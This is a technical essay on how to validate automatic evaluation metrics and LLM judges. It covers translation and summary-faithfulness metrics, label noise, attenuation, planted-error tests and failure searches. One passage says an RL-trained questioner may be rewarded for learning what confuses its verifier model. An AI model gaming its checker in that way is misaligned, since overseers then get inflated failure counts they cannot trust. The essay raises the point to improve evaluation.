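BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation and penalises translations that are too short. According to the review by Oliva and colleagues, BLEU's creators validated it on Chinese-to-English translation using a Pearson correlation over whole systems. That supported using BLEU to compare the systems of the time on that kind of text, but it didn't show that BLEU could grade a single sentence.

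Oliva and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics have often failed to correlate strongly with human judgement ever since, partly because they give low scores to correct translations that use different words. Agreement is also lower when the reference translation is poor. In the 2025 round, BLEU's system-level agreement was 0.15 lower in language pairs where human raters judged the reference poor than in pairs where they judged it good. Studies of ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, contradict each other. One found its most common version the weakest of the family on news summaries, and a later study found the same version the strongest on a different dataset.

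Agreement also varies with the quality of the outputs a metric scores. Oliva and colleagues cite work on text generation in which overlap metrics could identify poor systems but were poor at separating middling outputs from good ones. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) found the reverse for translation metrics, which became more accurate as translation quality rose. It also found that the ranking of metrics changed with the translation system being scored. These results come from different tasks and metrics, so they needn't conflict, but they suggest that an agreement figure from one setting may not hold in another.

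Training a metric on human labels hasn't guaranteed its validity either. COMET-22 was trained on ratings from earlier WMT rounds, yet it ranked below BLEU at evaluating systems in 2025. With the translation systems that had probably been tuned on metrics excluded, the two scored almost the same, at 0.770 and 0.769.

The two dummy metrics in the table are called "sentinels." Their developers trained them on past human ratings but withheld some of the information needed to judge a translation. If a sentinel ranks well, the test is too easy or rewards something irrelevant. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports the sentinels' ranks in the 2024 round under four measures of segment-level agreement. The sentinel that received only the source text ranked 25th under three measures and 13th under the other. The one that received only the translation ranked between 6th and 16th.

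A metric that receives only the source text can still agree with human ratings, because every system translates hard texts less well. Any measure of agreement that compares translations of different texts will reward the metric for predicting difficulty. WMT now compares only translations of the same text, which is why the source-only sentinel fell to 0.193 in 2025. That sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the annotators rated the translations equally. The translation-only sentinel is harder to counter because it can detect clumsy writing, and clumsy translations are often inaccurate too. But it cannot distinguish an accurate translation from a fluent one about something else.

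This makes the sentinels a useful baseline. BLEU's 0.543 on segments is well above zero but only 0.049 above the score of a metric with no access to the source (0.494). Researchers could run the same control on summary faithfulness by giving a metric the summary without the hospital letter. Any agreement with human labels would then have to come from something other than checking the summary against the letter.

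The mix of systems in the test can also favour one kind of metric. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that WMT's usual set-up rewards metrics sensitive to lost or altered meaning over those sensitive to awkward language. After the paper added artificial translation systems to balance the two, CometKiwi 22 XXL fell behind a version of MetricX that it had significantly outperformed in the original set-up.

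WMT also invites researchers to submit "challenge sets", collections of examples built to make metrics fail. In 2025 these showed that metrics could still give good scores to fluent text with an irrelevant meaning. But the latest round's rules for score prediction (WMT, 2026) base the official results on correlation with human judgements and don't count performance on challenge sets.

Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that small open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, matched human judgements of whole systems more closely than older neural metrics did and also exceeded the level of agreement between human annotators. The organisers' overview of the latest round is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme for the October 2026 conference.

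### When the labels are wrong

A metric that agrees with human labels more closely than annotators agree with each other may be more accurate than the annotators, or it may have learned their mistakes. These two cases are hard to tell apart.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures. A labeller marks 60 of them as failures and wrongly marks 18 of the 900 sound outputs. A perfect metric flags the 100 failures and nothing else. It agrees with the labels on 60 failures and 882 sound outputs, which is 94.2% of the total. Chance agreement is 0.100 × 0.078 + 0.900 × 0.922 = 0.838, so the metric's kappa is (0.942 − 0.838) / (1 − 0.838), or about 0.64. Measured against the labels, its precision appears to be only 60%, because 40 of its correct flags count as false alarms.

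A metric that copies the labeller exactly scores 1.0 on both agreement and kappa but misses 40 failures. A developer who chooses between the two metrics by their agreement with the labels will choose the one that copies the labeller.

A second labeller who is exactly as accurate as the first but makes mistakes independently would agree with the first on about 92% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.42. The perfect metric agrees with either labeller more closely than the two agree with each other. The copy also exceeds that level of agreement with the labeller it copies.

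Random errors in the labels also limit the correlation that even a perfect metric can reach. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of labels).

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent rounds of measurement. If the labels have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect metric will correlate with them at only √0.64 = 0.8. A metric with an observed correlation of 0.6 would then have a true correlation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, provided its own scores are perfectly repeatable. Developers can raise the 0.8 limit by averaging several labellers. Averaging two raises the reliability to 0.78 and the limit to 0.88.

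The formula assumes that the errors in the labels are unrelated to the errors in the metric. Across the 1,000 outputs, the two annotators' verdicts correlate at 0.42, so the limit is √0.42, or 0.65. The perfect metric's correlation with the labels is 0.65, while the copy's is 1.0, far above the limit. A metric with excellent judgement can therefore correlate with the labels more strongly than the annotators correlate with each other. But if its correlation clearly exceeds the square root of the annotators' correlation, and the reliability estimate is sound, the metric is probably reproducing the annotators' errors.

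Attenuation will also affect a new WMT task. WMT (2026) asked entrants to identify error-free segments that could be released without a human check. It ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no labels. If the task's labels were like the ones in this example, a perfect entry would score 0.65.

Entrants also had to choose a cutoff without knowing how the new labels would behave, because WMT had switched to showing annotators three translations side by side. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, looked for prompts whose score on the old labels stayed nearly level over a wide range of cutoffs, and accepted a slightly lower peak score. This protects against labels that are a little stricter or more lenient than before, but not against errors that annotators overlook under both methods.

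### Correcting a metric with a labelled sample

Sometimes the question is how many outputs are failures, and not which ones. An imperfect metric can answer this if someone has measured its errors on a labelled sample. Suppose it flags 12% of summaries, and the sample shows a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

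Solving for the failure rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 summaries, the metric has flagged about 75 of the 93 failures, plus 45 sound summaries. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimated failure rate would be 6.8%. The formula also requires the metric to have the same error rates on new summaries as on the labelled sample.

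Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, works for numerical scores as well. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts it to comparing two translation systems. Suppose a metric puts system 1 ahead by 4.0 points on 10,000 texts that no human has rated. On 200 other texts, the metric puts system 1 ahead by 3.5 points, but human raters put it ahead by only 1.5. The metric overstates the lead by 2.0 points there, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points.

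The general version includes a weight, λ, that sets how much the metric counts:

estimate = λ × (metric's average difference on unrated texts) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on rated texts.

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the metric is, because the second term removes the metric's bias, which is measured on the rated texts. The best λ depends on how strongly the metric's differences between systems correlate with the human ones. If unrated texts greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 saves about 36%, so 640 ratings give the same precision as 1,000.

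Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets and suggest ranking metrics by how much human work they save. This use is more modest than replacing human raters, because the developer no longer has to show that the metric measures translation quality. The human ratings measure quality, and the metric only makes the estimate more precise.

Neither method can correct errors in the labels, though. "Unbiased" means that the estimate is right on average about what the human raters would have said. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the perfect metric flags 10% of them, which is the true failure rate. Judged against the labels, its sensitivity is 60/78, or 0.77, and its specificity is 882/922, or 0.957. With those figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns the correct 10% into 7.8%, the share the labeller marked. Prediction-powered inference makes the same change, subtracting 2.2 points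 because the metric's rate on the labelled sample is 2.2 points above the labeller's.

### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Latent-class models can be used to estimate how accurate each labeller is without treating any set of labels as the truth. In these models, every output is either a failure or sound, but its class is hidden, and each labeller has an unknown sensitivity and specificity. Fitting the model gives the values that best explain how often the labellers agree and disagree. An automatic metric can be one of the labellers.

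This can work only if the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three labellers who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, and because the patterns' shares add up to 1, the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the failure rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two labellers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. A developer with two labellers can solve this by collecting two groups of outputs with different failure rates, as long as each labeller's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That gives six numbers and six unknowns. The developer also has to assume that the labellers do better than chance, because the same data would fit equally well with "failure" and "sound" swapped.

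The most important assumption is that the labellers' mistakes are independent within each class. Suppose there are two groups of three labellers. In the first, each labeller catches a random 60% of the failures. In the second, all three have received only the first page of each hospital letter, so they catch the 60 out of 100 failures that the first page reveals and treat the other 40 like sound summaries. In both groups, each labeller wrongly marks 2% of the summaries that look sound.

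| Per 1,000 summaries, 100 of them failures | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries each labeller marks | 78 | 79 |
| Kappa between two labellers | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Failures marked by at least one of the three | 94 | 62 |
| Failure rate from a latent-class model | 10% | 6% |
| Labeller sensitivity from the same model | 60% | 100% |

The model recovers the truth when the labellers' misses are independent, even though each labeller misses 40 failures, but when they share a blind spot, it estimates that they catch every failure. It also fits that data perfectly, so the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the labels. The labels with the blind spot even look better because their kappa is much higher. Adding more labellers who have only the same page wouldn't help, but adding one who has the whole letter, or planting some errors about the second page, might.

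Economists face a similar problem when they use language models to measure things like policy uncertainty, for which there may be no trustworthy standard. In *Construct Validity*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) suggest using Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions to filter candidate measures. Researchers list the candidates and set minimum correlations with related quantities, maximum correlations with distinct ones, and a minimum difference between groups that ought to differ. They then report the range of conclusions from all the measures that pass. This method doesn't require independent errors, but researchers must justify the list of candidates and every threshold. Dell and Rambachan also warn that when measures are easy to produce, it is easy to search for one that gives the desired result. A developer who tries fifty grading prompts and keeps the one that best matches the labels runs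 a similar risk.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Attenuation and latent-class models both treat disagreement between raters as a sign that somebody made a mistake. Often nobody did.

Suppose ten people label two summaries. The first adds harmless background that isn't in the letter, and six people call it unfaithful. The second contains the false operation date, and only three notice. Someone then shows each rater the relevant lines of the letter and asks again. The seven who missed the date will probably change their minds. The four who accepted the background probably won't, because they already knew it wasn't in the letter and disagree with the other six about whether harmless additions make a summary unfaithful.

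Two ways to separate error from real disagreement are to ask raters again with the evidence in view and to look at each rater's other labels. Errors tend to be scattered, whereas a rater who tolerates background information will do so consistently across summaries.

The usual remedy, a majority vote, handles both summaries badly. The summary with the false date passes by seven votes to three, and the six-to-four split over background becomes a plain "unfaithful". If the developer has a particular definition in mind, they can address that split by writing the definition into the guidelines. If readers really do differ in what they want, the split is worth keeping, and a good metric would predict that about 60% of readers will object.

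The layout of the task also affects how much people disagree. Song, Riley and colleagues found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* that annotators agreed more when they saw two translations of the same text side by side than when they rated each translation alone. Some of the disagreement in older translation ratings therefore came from the procedure rather than the translations or the annotators' standards. The attenuation formula doesn't distinguish between these sources of disagreement. If raters disagree because they hold different standards, dividing the metric's correlation with their ratings by the square root of their reliability gives its correlation with an average opinion that perhaps none of them holds.

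## What does catching a known failure establish?

A tester who changes "12 March" to "12 May" in a faithful summary knows that the new version is wrong, even if every later reader overlooks the error. In an experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

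Planting also provides enough examples of failures that are too rare to collect. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested whether LLM judges notice bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Its labelled data contained almost no conceptual errors of that kind, so it planted defects in 120 sound responses. Half were one-digit slips in an intermediate value, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. Four judges recognised at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

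The idea comes from software engineering. Mohammadi notes in *trajectory-judge* (2026) that for about half a century programmers have tested their tests by putting small bugs into working code and counting how many the tests catch.

### Planted failures and discovered failures

People use "failure detection" to mean either planting failures and counting how many a metric flags, or searching for unknown failures in a model or a metric.

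If a tester plants 100 errors and the metric flags 70, its sensitivity to those errors is 70%, but this doesn't measure its sensitivity to errors the tester didn't plant. A search can prove the existence of errors that no tester would have thought to plant, but the total number of errors is unknown, so 70 confirmed discoveries might be 70 out of 80 or 70 out of 8,000.

### Building a planted test

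The tester starts from a sound output, which can be hard to find. Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges notice facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. They checked 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If a judge had flagged one of those notes, it would have been right, but the test would have recorded a false alarm. The researchers therefore repaired the notes before planting any errors.

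The tester then introduces one failure and checks that the edit worked. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the edits passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a language model checks that each planted medical error is of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding grammar. Programmatic checks and a review by clinicians supplement this check. Edits can also change too much. In tests of *GENIE* (2026), a novelty metric, annotators found that edits meant to alter only a text's plot, social atmosphere or perspective also altered other features.

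Next, the metric scores both versions. Scoring only the faulty one would reward a metric for being suspicious of everything. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk and gave LLM judges 100 sound runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. A judge based on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all of the sound ones. The study's main measure, paired discrimination, exposes this:

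paired discrimination = share of faulty outputs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged.

The Llama judge scored −0.01. Another judge, based on Qwen2.5-14B, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the sound run, so its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the sound runs. Both models are small and date from 2024, but any judge given only the request and the reply would also have zero paired discrimination on these faults.

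Fox and colleagues use a version of this measure for scores instead of flags. They count how often a judge scores the flawed note below its sound twin, with ties counted as half. Diagnosticity, a measure for explanation metrics, also compares known pairs. But in everyday use, a judge receives only one note. The best of Fox and colleagues' eight basic judge designs scored 0.63 on pairs in which one note was missing a fact, where guessing gives 0.5. On single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a gap small enough to be chance.

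A tester can also add increasing amounts of damage and check whether the score falls with each increase, as Eigler and colleagues do with six levels. *SAGE* (2025), which tests measures of similarity between texts, inserts or removes increasing amounts of content and gives a measure top marks only if its score falls in a straight line.

Whether a score should fall in a straight line as errors are added depends on its purpose. In a ten-sentence summary, each supported sentence might score 1 and each sentence with a false date 0. As the number of false dates rises from zero to three, metric A from the hospital example, which averages the sentence scores, falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Metric B, which takes the lowest sentence score, falls to 0 at the first false date and stays there. Metric A passes the dose test perfectly, but with a cutoff of 0.70 it doesn't flag the summary until the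 fourth false date.

The results can also depend on which language model writes the damaged texts. For questions and answers in Czech, Eigler and colleagues' ranking of metrics correlated with the ranking from human ratings at 0.78 to 0.96. For news summaries, the correlation was 0.83 when one model wrote the damaged texts and 0.04 when another did, even though both had instructions with worked examples. One of the best results in translation, for Czech to Ukrainian, was partly accidental because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore did badly by either method, which made the metrics easier to rank.

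### Why benign edits are needed

Suppose a metric scores an edited sentence by the share of the original sentence's words it keeps. The original is "The patient had hip surgery on 12 March without complications", and the letter supports all of it.

| Edited sentence | Faithful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had hip surgery on 12 May without complications | no, one error | 0.9 |
| The patient had knee surgery on 12 May without complications | no, two errors | 0.8 |
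| The patient had knee surgery on 12 May with complications | no, three errors | 0.7 |
| On 12 March the patient underwent an uncomplicated hip operation | yes | 0.6 |

The metric lowers its score for every planted error, and the score falls further with each added error, so it would pass both the paired test and the dose test. Yet it gives its lowest score to the only faithful sentence because it measures change rather than faithfulness, and only the benign edit reveals this problem.

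A benign edit should change about as much text as the planted failure. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested LLM judges of AI agents that order drugs and tests through patient records. The planted faults included multiplying a dose by ten. The benign edits included adding a trailing zero to a reported number, which looks similar but doesn't affect the patient. This is a good control for faults in numbers, but a weaker one for faults that delete a whole step, which would need to be compared with deleting a step that didn't matter.

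Testers also have to check that benign edits preserve the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test questions, uses an LLM judge to decide whether each new version keeps the original meaning. It also measures how much the text changed, since a judge would easily approve a nearly identical version. Formatting changes kept the meaning every time, but edits to individual words did so only 74% of the time. To test the judge, the developers included edits designed to change the meaning, and it accepted only 15% of them.

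### From the test to real use

Precision falls as failures become rarer, and in a planted test the tester decides how common they are. If a metric with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity scores 100 planted failures and 100 sound outputs, it correctly flags 90 failures and wrongly flags 5 sound outputs, so about 95% of its flags are right.

On 10,000 real outputs, of which 1% are failures, the same metric flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 outputs that are not failures, so only 15% of its 585 flags are right. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 90 outputs, which would require a specificity of about 99.1%.

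Confirming such a high specificity takes more sound outputs than many tests include. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 sound runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs were faulty, 100% of the judge's warnings would be right at the observed false-alarm rate, but only 55% would be right at a rate of 3.6%. Lowering the top of the interval to 0.9% would take about 400 sound runs without a false alarm. An estimated 25% of warnings from the strongest judge in Ghafouri's study would be right if 1% of runs were faulty.

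The tester also decides how common each type of failure is. Suppose a metric has a sensitivity of 0.95 to added or altered facts and 0.35 to omissions. Its overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is:

- half added or altered, half omitted: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65
- 10% added or altered, 90% omitted: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.41

These sensitivities are hypothetical, but medical notes have much the same problem. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on pairs with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on pairs with omissions. A test consisting mostly of invented facts would make these judges look far better than they would be in a clinic.

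A wrong sensitivity also distorts estimates of how often a system fails. Suppose 10% of outputs are failures, and the metric has a sensitivity of 0.41 on natural failures and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 0.041 + 0.045 = 8.6% of outputs. A developer who uses the sensitivity measured on planted failures, 0.65, in the Rogan–Gladen formula gets a failure rate of (0.086 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 6% instead of 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that also uses a judge's error rates but lets them differ between groups of outputs.

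Reporting sensitivity separately for each type of failure prevents some of this. The grader that came with Ghafouri's benchmark caught 91% of all the planted faults, including every fault of seven types, but none of the 38 in which the agent skipped a required laboratory test. Only ordinary runs could show how often this blind spot mattered. Ghafouri looked at 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted, and a rule-based checker flagged nine of them. In all nine, the agent had decided that no order was needed but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

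A developer who has separate figures for each failure type can reweight them to match the natural mix. Reweighting still assumes that a planted failure is as easy to catch as a natural one of the same type. Mohammadi checked this by having Qwen2.5-14B work at the support desk in 60 episodes. A set of rules found 13 failures, all of them cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%), but it caught only 6 of these 13 (46%). In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted early stops followed this pattern. Thirteen failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Even so, a drop this large within one failure type is a good reason not to assume that a judge will catch natural failures as often as planted ones.

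Medical researchers call this kind of variation between settings the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

### Confirming a discovered failure

Searching models' actual behavior for failures avoids the problem of unrealistic planted ones, but nobody knows in advance which of the apparent failures are real. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for questions that language models answer wrongly. The system tests models rather than metrics, but it depends on a metric because it uses an LLM judge to identify wrong answers.

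ProbeLLM starts with questions from an existing benchmark. It repeatedly picks an earlier question and asks a language model, usually GPT-5.2, to write either a close variant or a question on a new topic. The question writer can search the web and run code to establish the reference answer. The target model then answers, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference. To choose where to look next, the system gives each branch of the search a priority:

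priority = failure rate so far + β × √(ln(attempts from the parent) / attempts on this branch).

The constant β sets how much the search favours unexplored branches. If β is 0.5 and the parent has had 22 attempts, a branch with 12 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. A branch with one failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12, so the search picks that branch even though it has a lower failure rate.

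Finally, the system groups similar failures into "failure modes" and has a language model describe each one. In one example, a model designing a library database correctly put authors in a separate table but also stored the author's name in the book table, so a name change would have to be made in both places.

Five annotators, four of them doctoral students, checked samples of this work.

| What the annotators checked | Result |
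|---|---|
| The question can be answered | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| The LLM judge's verdict is correct | 100% |
| Picking out the one failure that belongs to another group (guessing gives 20%) | 93.3% |
| The description fits the failures (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.27 |

Human judgement is needed here too, but the task is easier than unaided labelling. The annotators who checked a reference answer also saw the evidence for it, so they didn't have to notice the failure themselves or know the answer in advance. The raters who missed the false operation date were in the same position once someone showed them the relevant lines of the letter.

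The judge's perfect score means less than it seems to, because both the judge and the annotators compared the model's answer with the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, both will call a correct answer a failure. Suppose six reference answers in 100 are wrong and a strong model gets all six questions right. ProbeLLM will then report six failures that aren't real. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29% as a target, so in the worst case about a fifth of its errors would be mistakes in the answer key. For a weak model with an error rate of 80%, the same six mistakes would hardly matter. Huang and colleagues also don't state how many items the annotators checked, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 100% score.

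### When confirmation is circular

Confirming a failure is not circular when the evidence doesn't depend on the metric's verdict. Someone can run a program to see whether it crashes, or read the hospital letter to see whether the operation was in March. A metric can make this easier by pointing to the evidence. One of Fox and colleagues' methods lists the facts in a consultation and checks the note for each, so its flags show which fact is missing. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which this method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the method on all ten.

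Confirmation of a failure can be circular when it comes from another model. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a system that trains one model, the questioner, to ask questions that a second model will get wrong, while a third, the verifier, decides whether each answer is a failure. The system found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. But the training rewards the questioner whenever the verifier reports a failure, even mistakenly, so part of its lead could come from learning what confuses the verifier. Finding out would require checking a sample of the failures against independent evidence.

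Using judge models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *EngTrace*, removing the judge from the same model family as the system under test changed the system's score by at most 0.006, so the judges didn't noticeably favour systems from their own model family. Yet each judge accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it was given from nearly all the systems tested.

People can also confirm a failure for circular reasons. If a search tool selects the evidence, it may omit a later page of the letter that corrects the date, and the reviewer will agree with the tool. Evidence also cannot settle disagreements about definitions. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, there is no evidence that a person could simply read to determine whether an explanation is faithful.

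### The failures that nobody found

Even if a person correctly checks every flagged output, the number of missed failures remains unknown. In the earlier example, the metric flagged 585 of 10,000 outputs, and 90 of those flags were right. Checking only the flagged outputs shows that the precision is 15%. But the metric may have missed 10 failures, for a sensitivity of 90%, or 910, for a sensitivity of 9%, and the flagged outputs would be the same in both cases.

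In medicine this is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that calculating accuracy from the verified patients alone overestimates the test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity.

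The remedy is to check some unflagged outputs too, but many need checking when failures are rare. Suppose someone checks a random 300 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs and finds no failures. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number checked, or 1%. As many as 94 failures could remain, so the sensitivity might be as low as 90/184, or 49%. One failure in the 300 would represent about 31 among all the unflagged outputs, giving an estimated sensitivity of 74%. Two failures would give 59%. The paper on the prostate test warns that statistical corrections are inadequate with so few false negatives.

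ProbeLLM's figures have the same limitation. Its search targets questions that models get wrong, so its error rates aren't the rates that users would experience. The rates also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error rate of 31% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Huang and colleagues found ten groups of failures in DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with four from existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that the benchmarks had missed something, but it doesn't show how many groups the search missed.

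The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that if a model fails on one question, it will fail on each similar question with probability at least p. The chance of finding another failure in n independent attempts is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 97% for p = 0.3 and ten attempts. The guarantee covers only questions similar to a failure the search has already found, so a model could still fail on every question about a topic the search never reached.

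## How do metrics of summary faithfulness fare under both tests?

People can check any summary against its source, and they can plant an error in a summary in seconds. Researchers have used both methods to test faithfulness metrics since about 2020, and metrics that do well on one kind of test have often done badly on the other.

### How the metrics work

Entailment metrics use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. SummaC (2022) compares every summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. It has the same weakness as metric A, because one false sentence barely lowers the average. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses a trained component instead of taking the best score.

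Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval and QAFactEval compare answers from the summary with answers from its source. One model writes a question from the summary, such as "When was the operation?", and another model answers it from the letter. The metric then compares "12 May" with "12 March". It misses the error if no question covers the date.

Trained checkers learn the task directly from examples. AlignScore (2023) uses a small language model trained on many related tasks. It splits long texts into parts and merges the scores. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4's accuracy at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost.

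Claim-splitting pipelines have a language model break a text into single statements, then check each one. The widely used software package RAGAS does this to both an answer and a reference answer and combines precision and recall into one score. The simplest method is to give a large language model the source and the summary and ask it for a score.

### Early tests with labels and planted errors

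*FRANK* (2021) collected model-written summaries and had people label their errors by type. *TRUE* converted the labels in 11 datasets, from summaries to dialogue, to a single yes-or-no label for each text, so that researchers could test metrics on individual texts instead of whole systems. Entailment and question-answering metrics did best on *TRUE* and tended to catch different errors.

*TRUE* also exposed errors in the human labels it used as its standard. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), *TRUE* examined 80 examples where all three of the best metrics disagreed with the label, and the annotator was wrong in 35 of them. In those 35 cases, all three metrics had been penalized for correct answers. The 80 examples were the most suspicious cases, so this doesn't show that 44% of all the labels were wrong.

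Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *Go Figure*, proposed five conditions for a valid metric:

- Its scores should fall between those of an unrelated summary and those of a reference summary.
- They should drop as errors accumulate.
- This should hold for different types of error.
- It should also hold for different kinds of text.
- The scores should correlate with human judgements.

The last condition makes agreement with people one requirement among several.

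To test the second condition, they planted one, two or three errors in reference summaries. Some metrics failed outright. For one-sentence BBC summaries with errors that didn't involve names, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 10.76 with one error to 10.92 with three. ROUGE-1 only counts words that the summary shares with the source article, and a false word can easily appear somewhere in it.

The question-answering metric FEQA seemed excellent by comparison. Its average score fell from 23.2 to 15.8 as the number of wrong names and other entities rose from one to three, giving a correlation of −1.00. Gabriel and colleagues then had people mark the errors in 250 model-written BBC summaries. FEQA's correlation with those errors should have been clearly negative, but it was 0.04. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words' meanings, had the strongest negative correlation,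 at −0.17.

These correlations aren't directly comparable. The −1.00 comes from three averages, each over hundreds of summaries, while the 0.04 comes from individual summaries, where random error isn't averaged out. Some of the drop would have occurred even if the planted errors had been perfectly realistic. Still, ROUGE-1 failed both tests, and Gabriel and colleagues concluded that planted errors are good at exposing weak metrics but that the most rigorous test requires expert labels.

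*AdvFact* (2021) was more adversarial. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, it altered texts in targeted ways to build 24 test sets, then tested six leading checkers on them.

### Why the best detector isn't the most consistent

*BUMP* contains 889 pairs of news summaries. Each pair is a reference summary and a copy that a crowdworker changed as little as possible to introduce one error. Crowdworkers were told which type of error to introduce in 693 pairs and could choose freely in the other 196. The following results are for the 693 pairs. "Consistency" is the share of pairs in which the metric scored the faulty summary lower.

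| Metric | Method | Consistency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | probability of the summary according to a language model | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| CoCo | change in that probability when relevant source text is removed | 90.8% | 0.56 |
| QAFactEval | question answering | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| Q² | question answering | 65.7% | 0.64 |
| FactCC | trained checker | 59.5% | 0.57 |

BARTScore had the highest consistency of the 12 metrics but came fifth on AUROC. Q² was second to last on consistency and second on AUROC.

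A metric can have perfect consistency but a low AUROC because consistency compares a summary only with its own altered copy, while AUROC also compares it with altered summaries of other articles. Suppose a metric gives ten faithful summaries the scores 1 through 10, because some articles have more predictable wording than others, and an error lowers any score by half a point. Consistency is perfect, since every faulty copy scores below its original. But the faithful summary that scored 3 is above only three of the ten faulty ones (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5). The faithful summary scores higher in 55 of all 100 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, and no cutoff would separate the two groups.

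Ties may help explain Q²'s opposite result. If none of its questions concerns the altered word, both versions get the same score. This tie counts as a failure in the consistency measure but as half a success in AUROC.

Which result matters depends on how the metric is used. Someone choosing between two versions of one summary needs a consistent metric, while a clinic deciding whether to send out a single summary needs one that works across different letters. Flaws in the original summaries also affect consistency less. Some of *BUMP*'s references may already have contained errors, but the edited versions would still be worse, so the comparison holds. AUROC counts those references as faithful.

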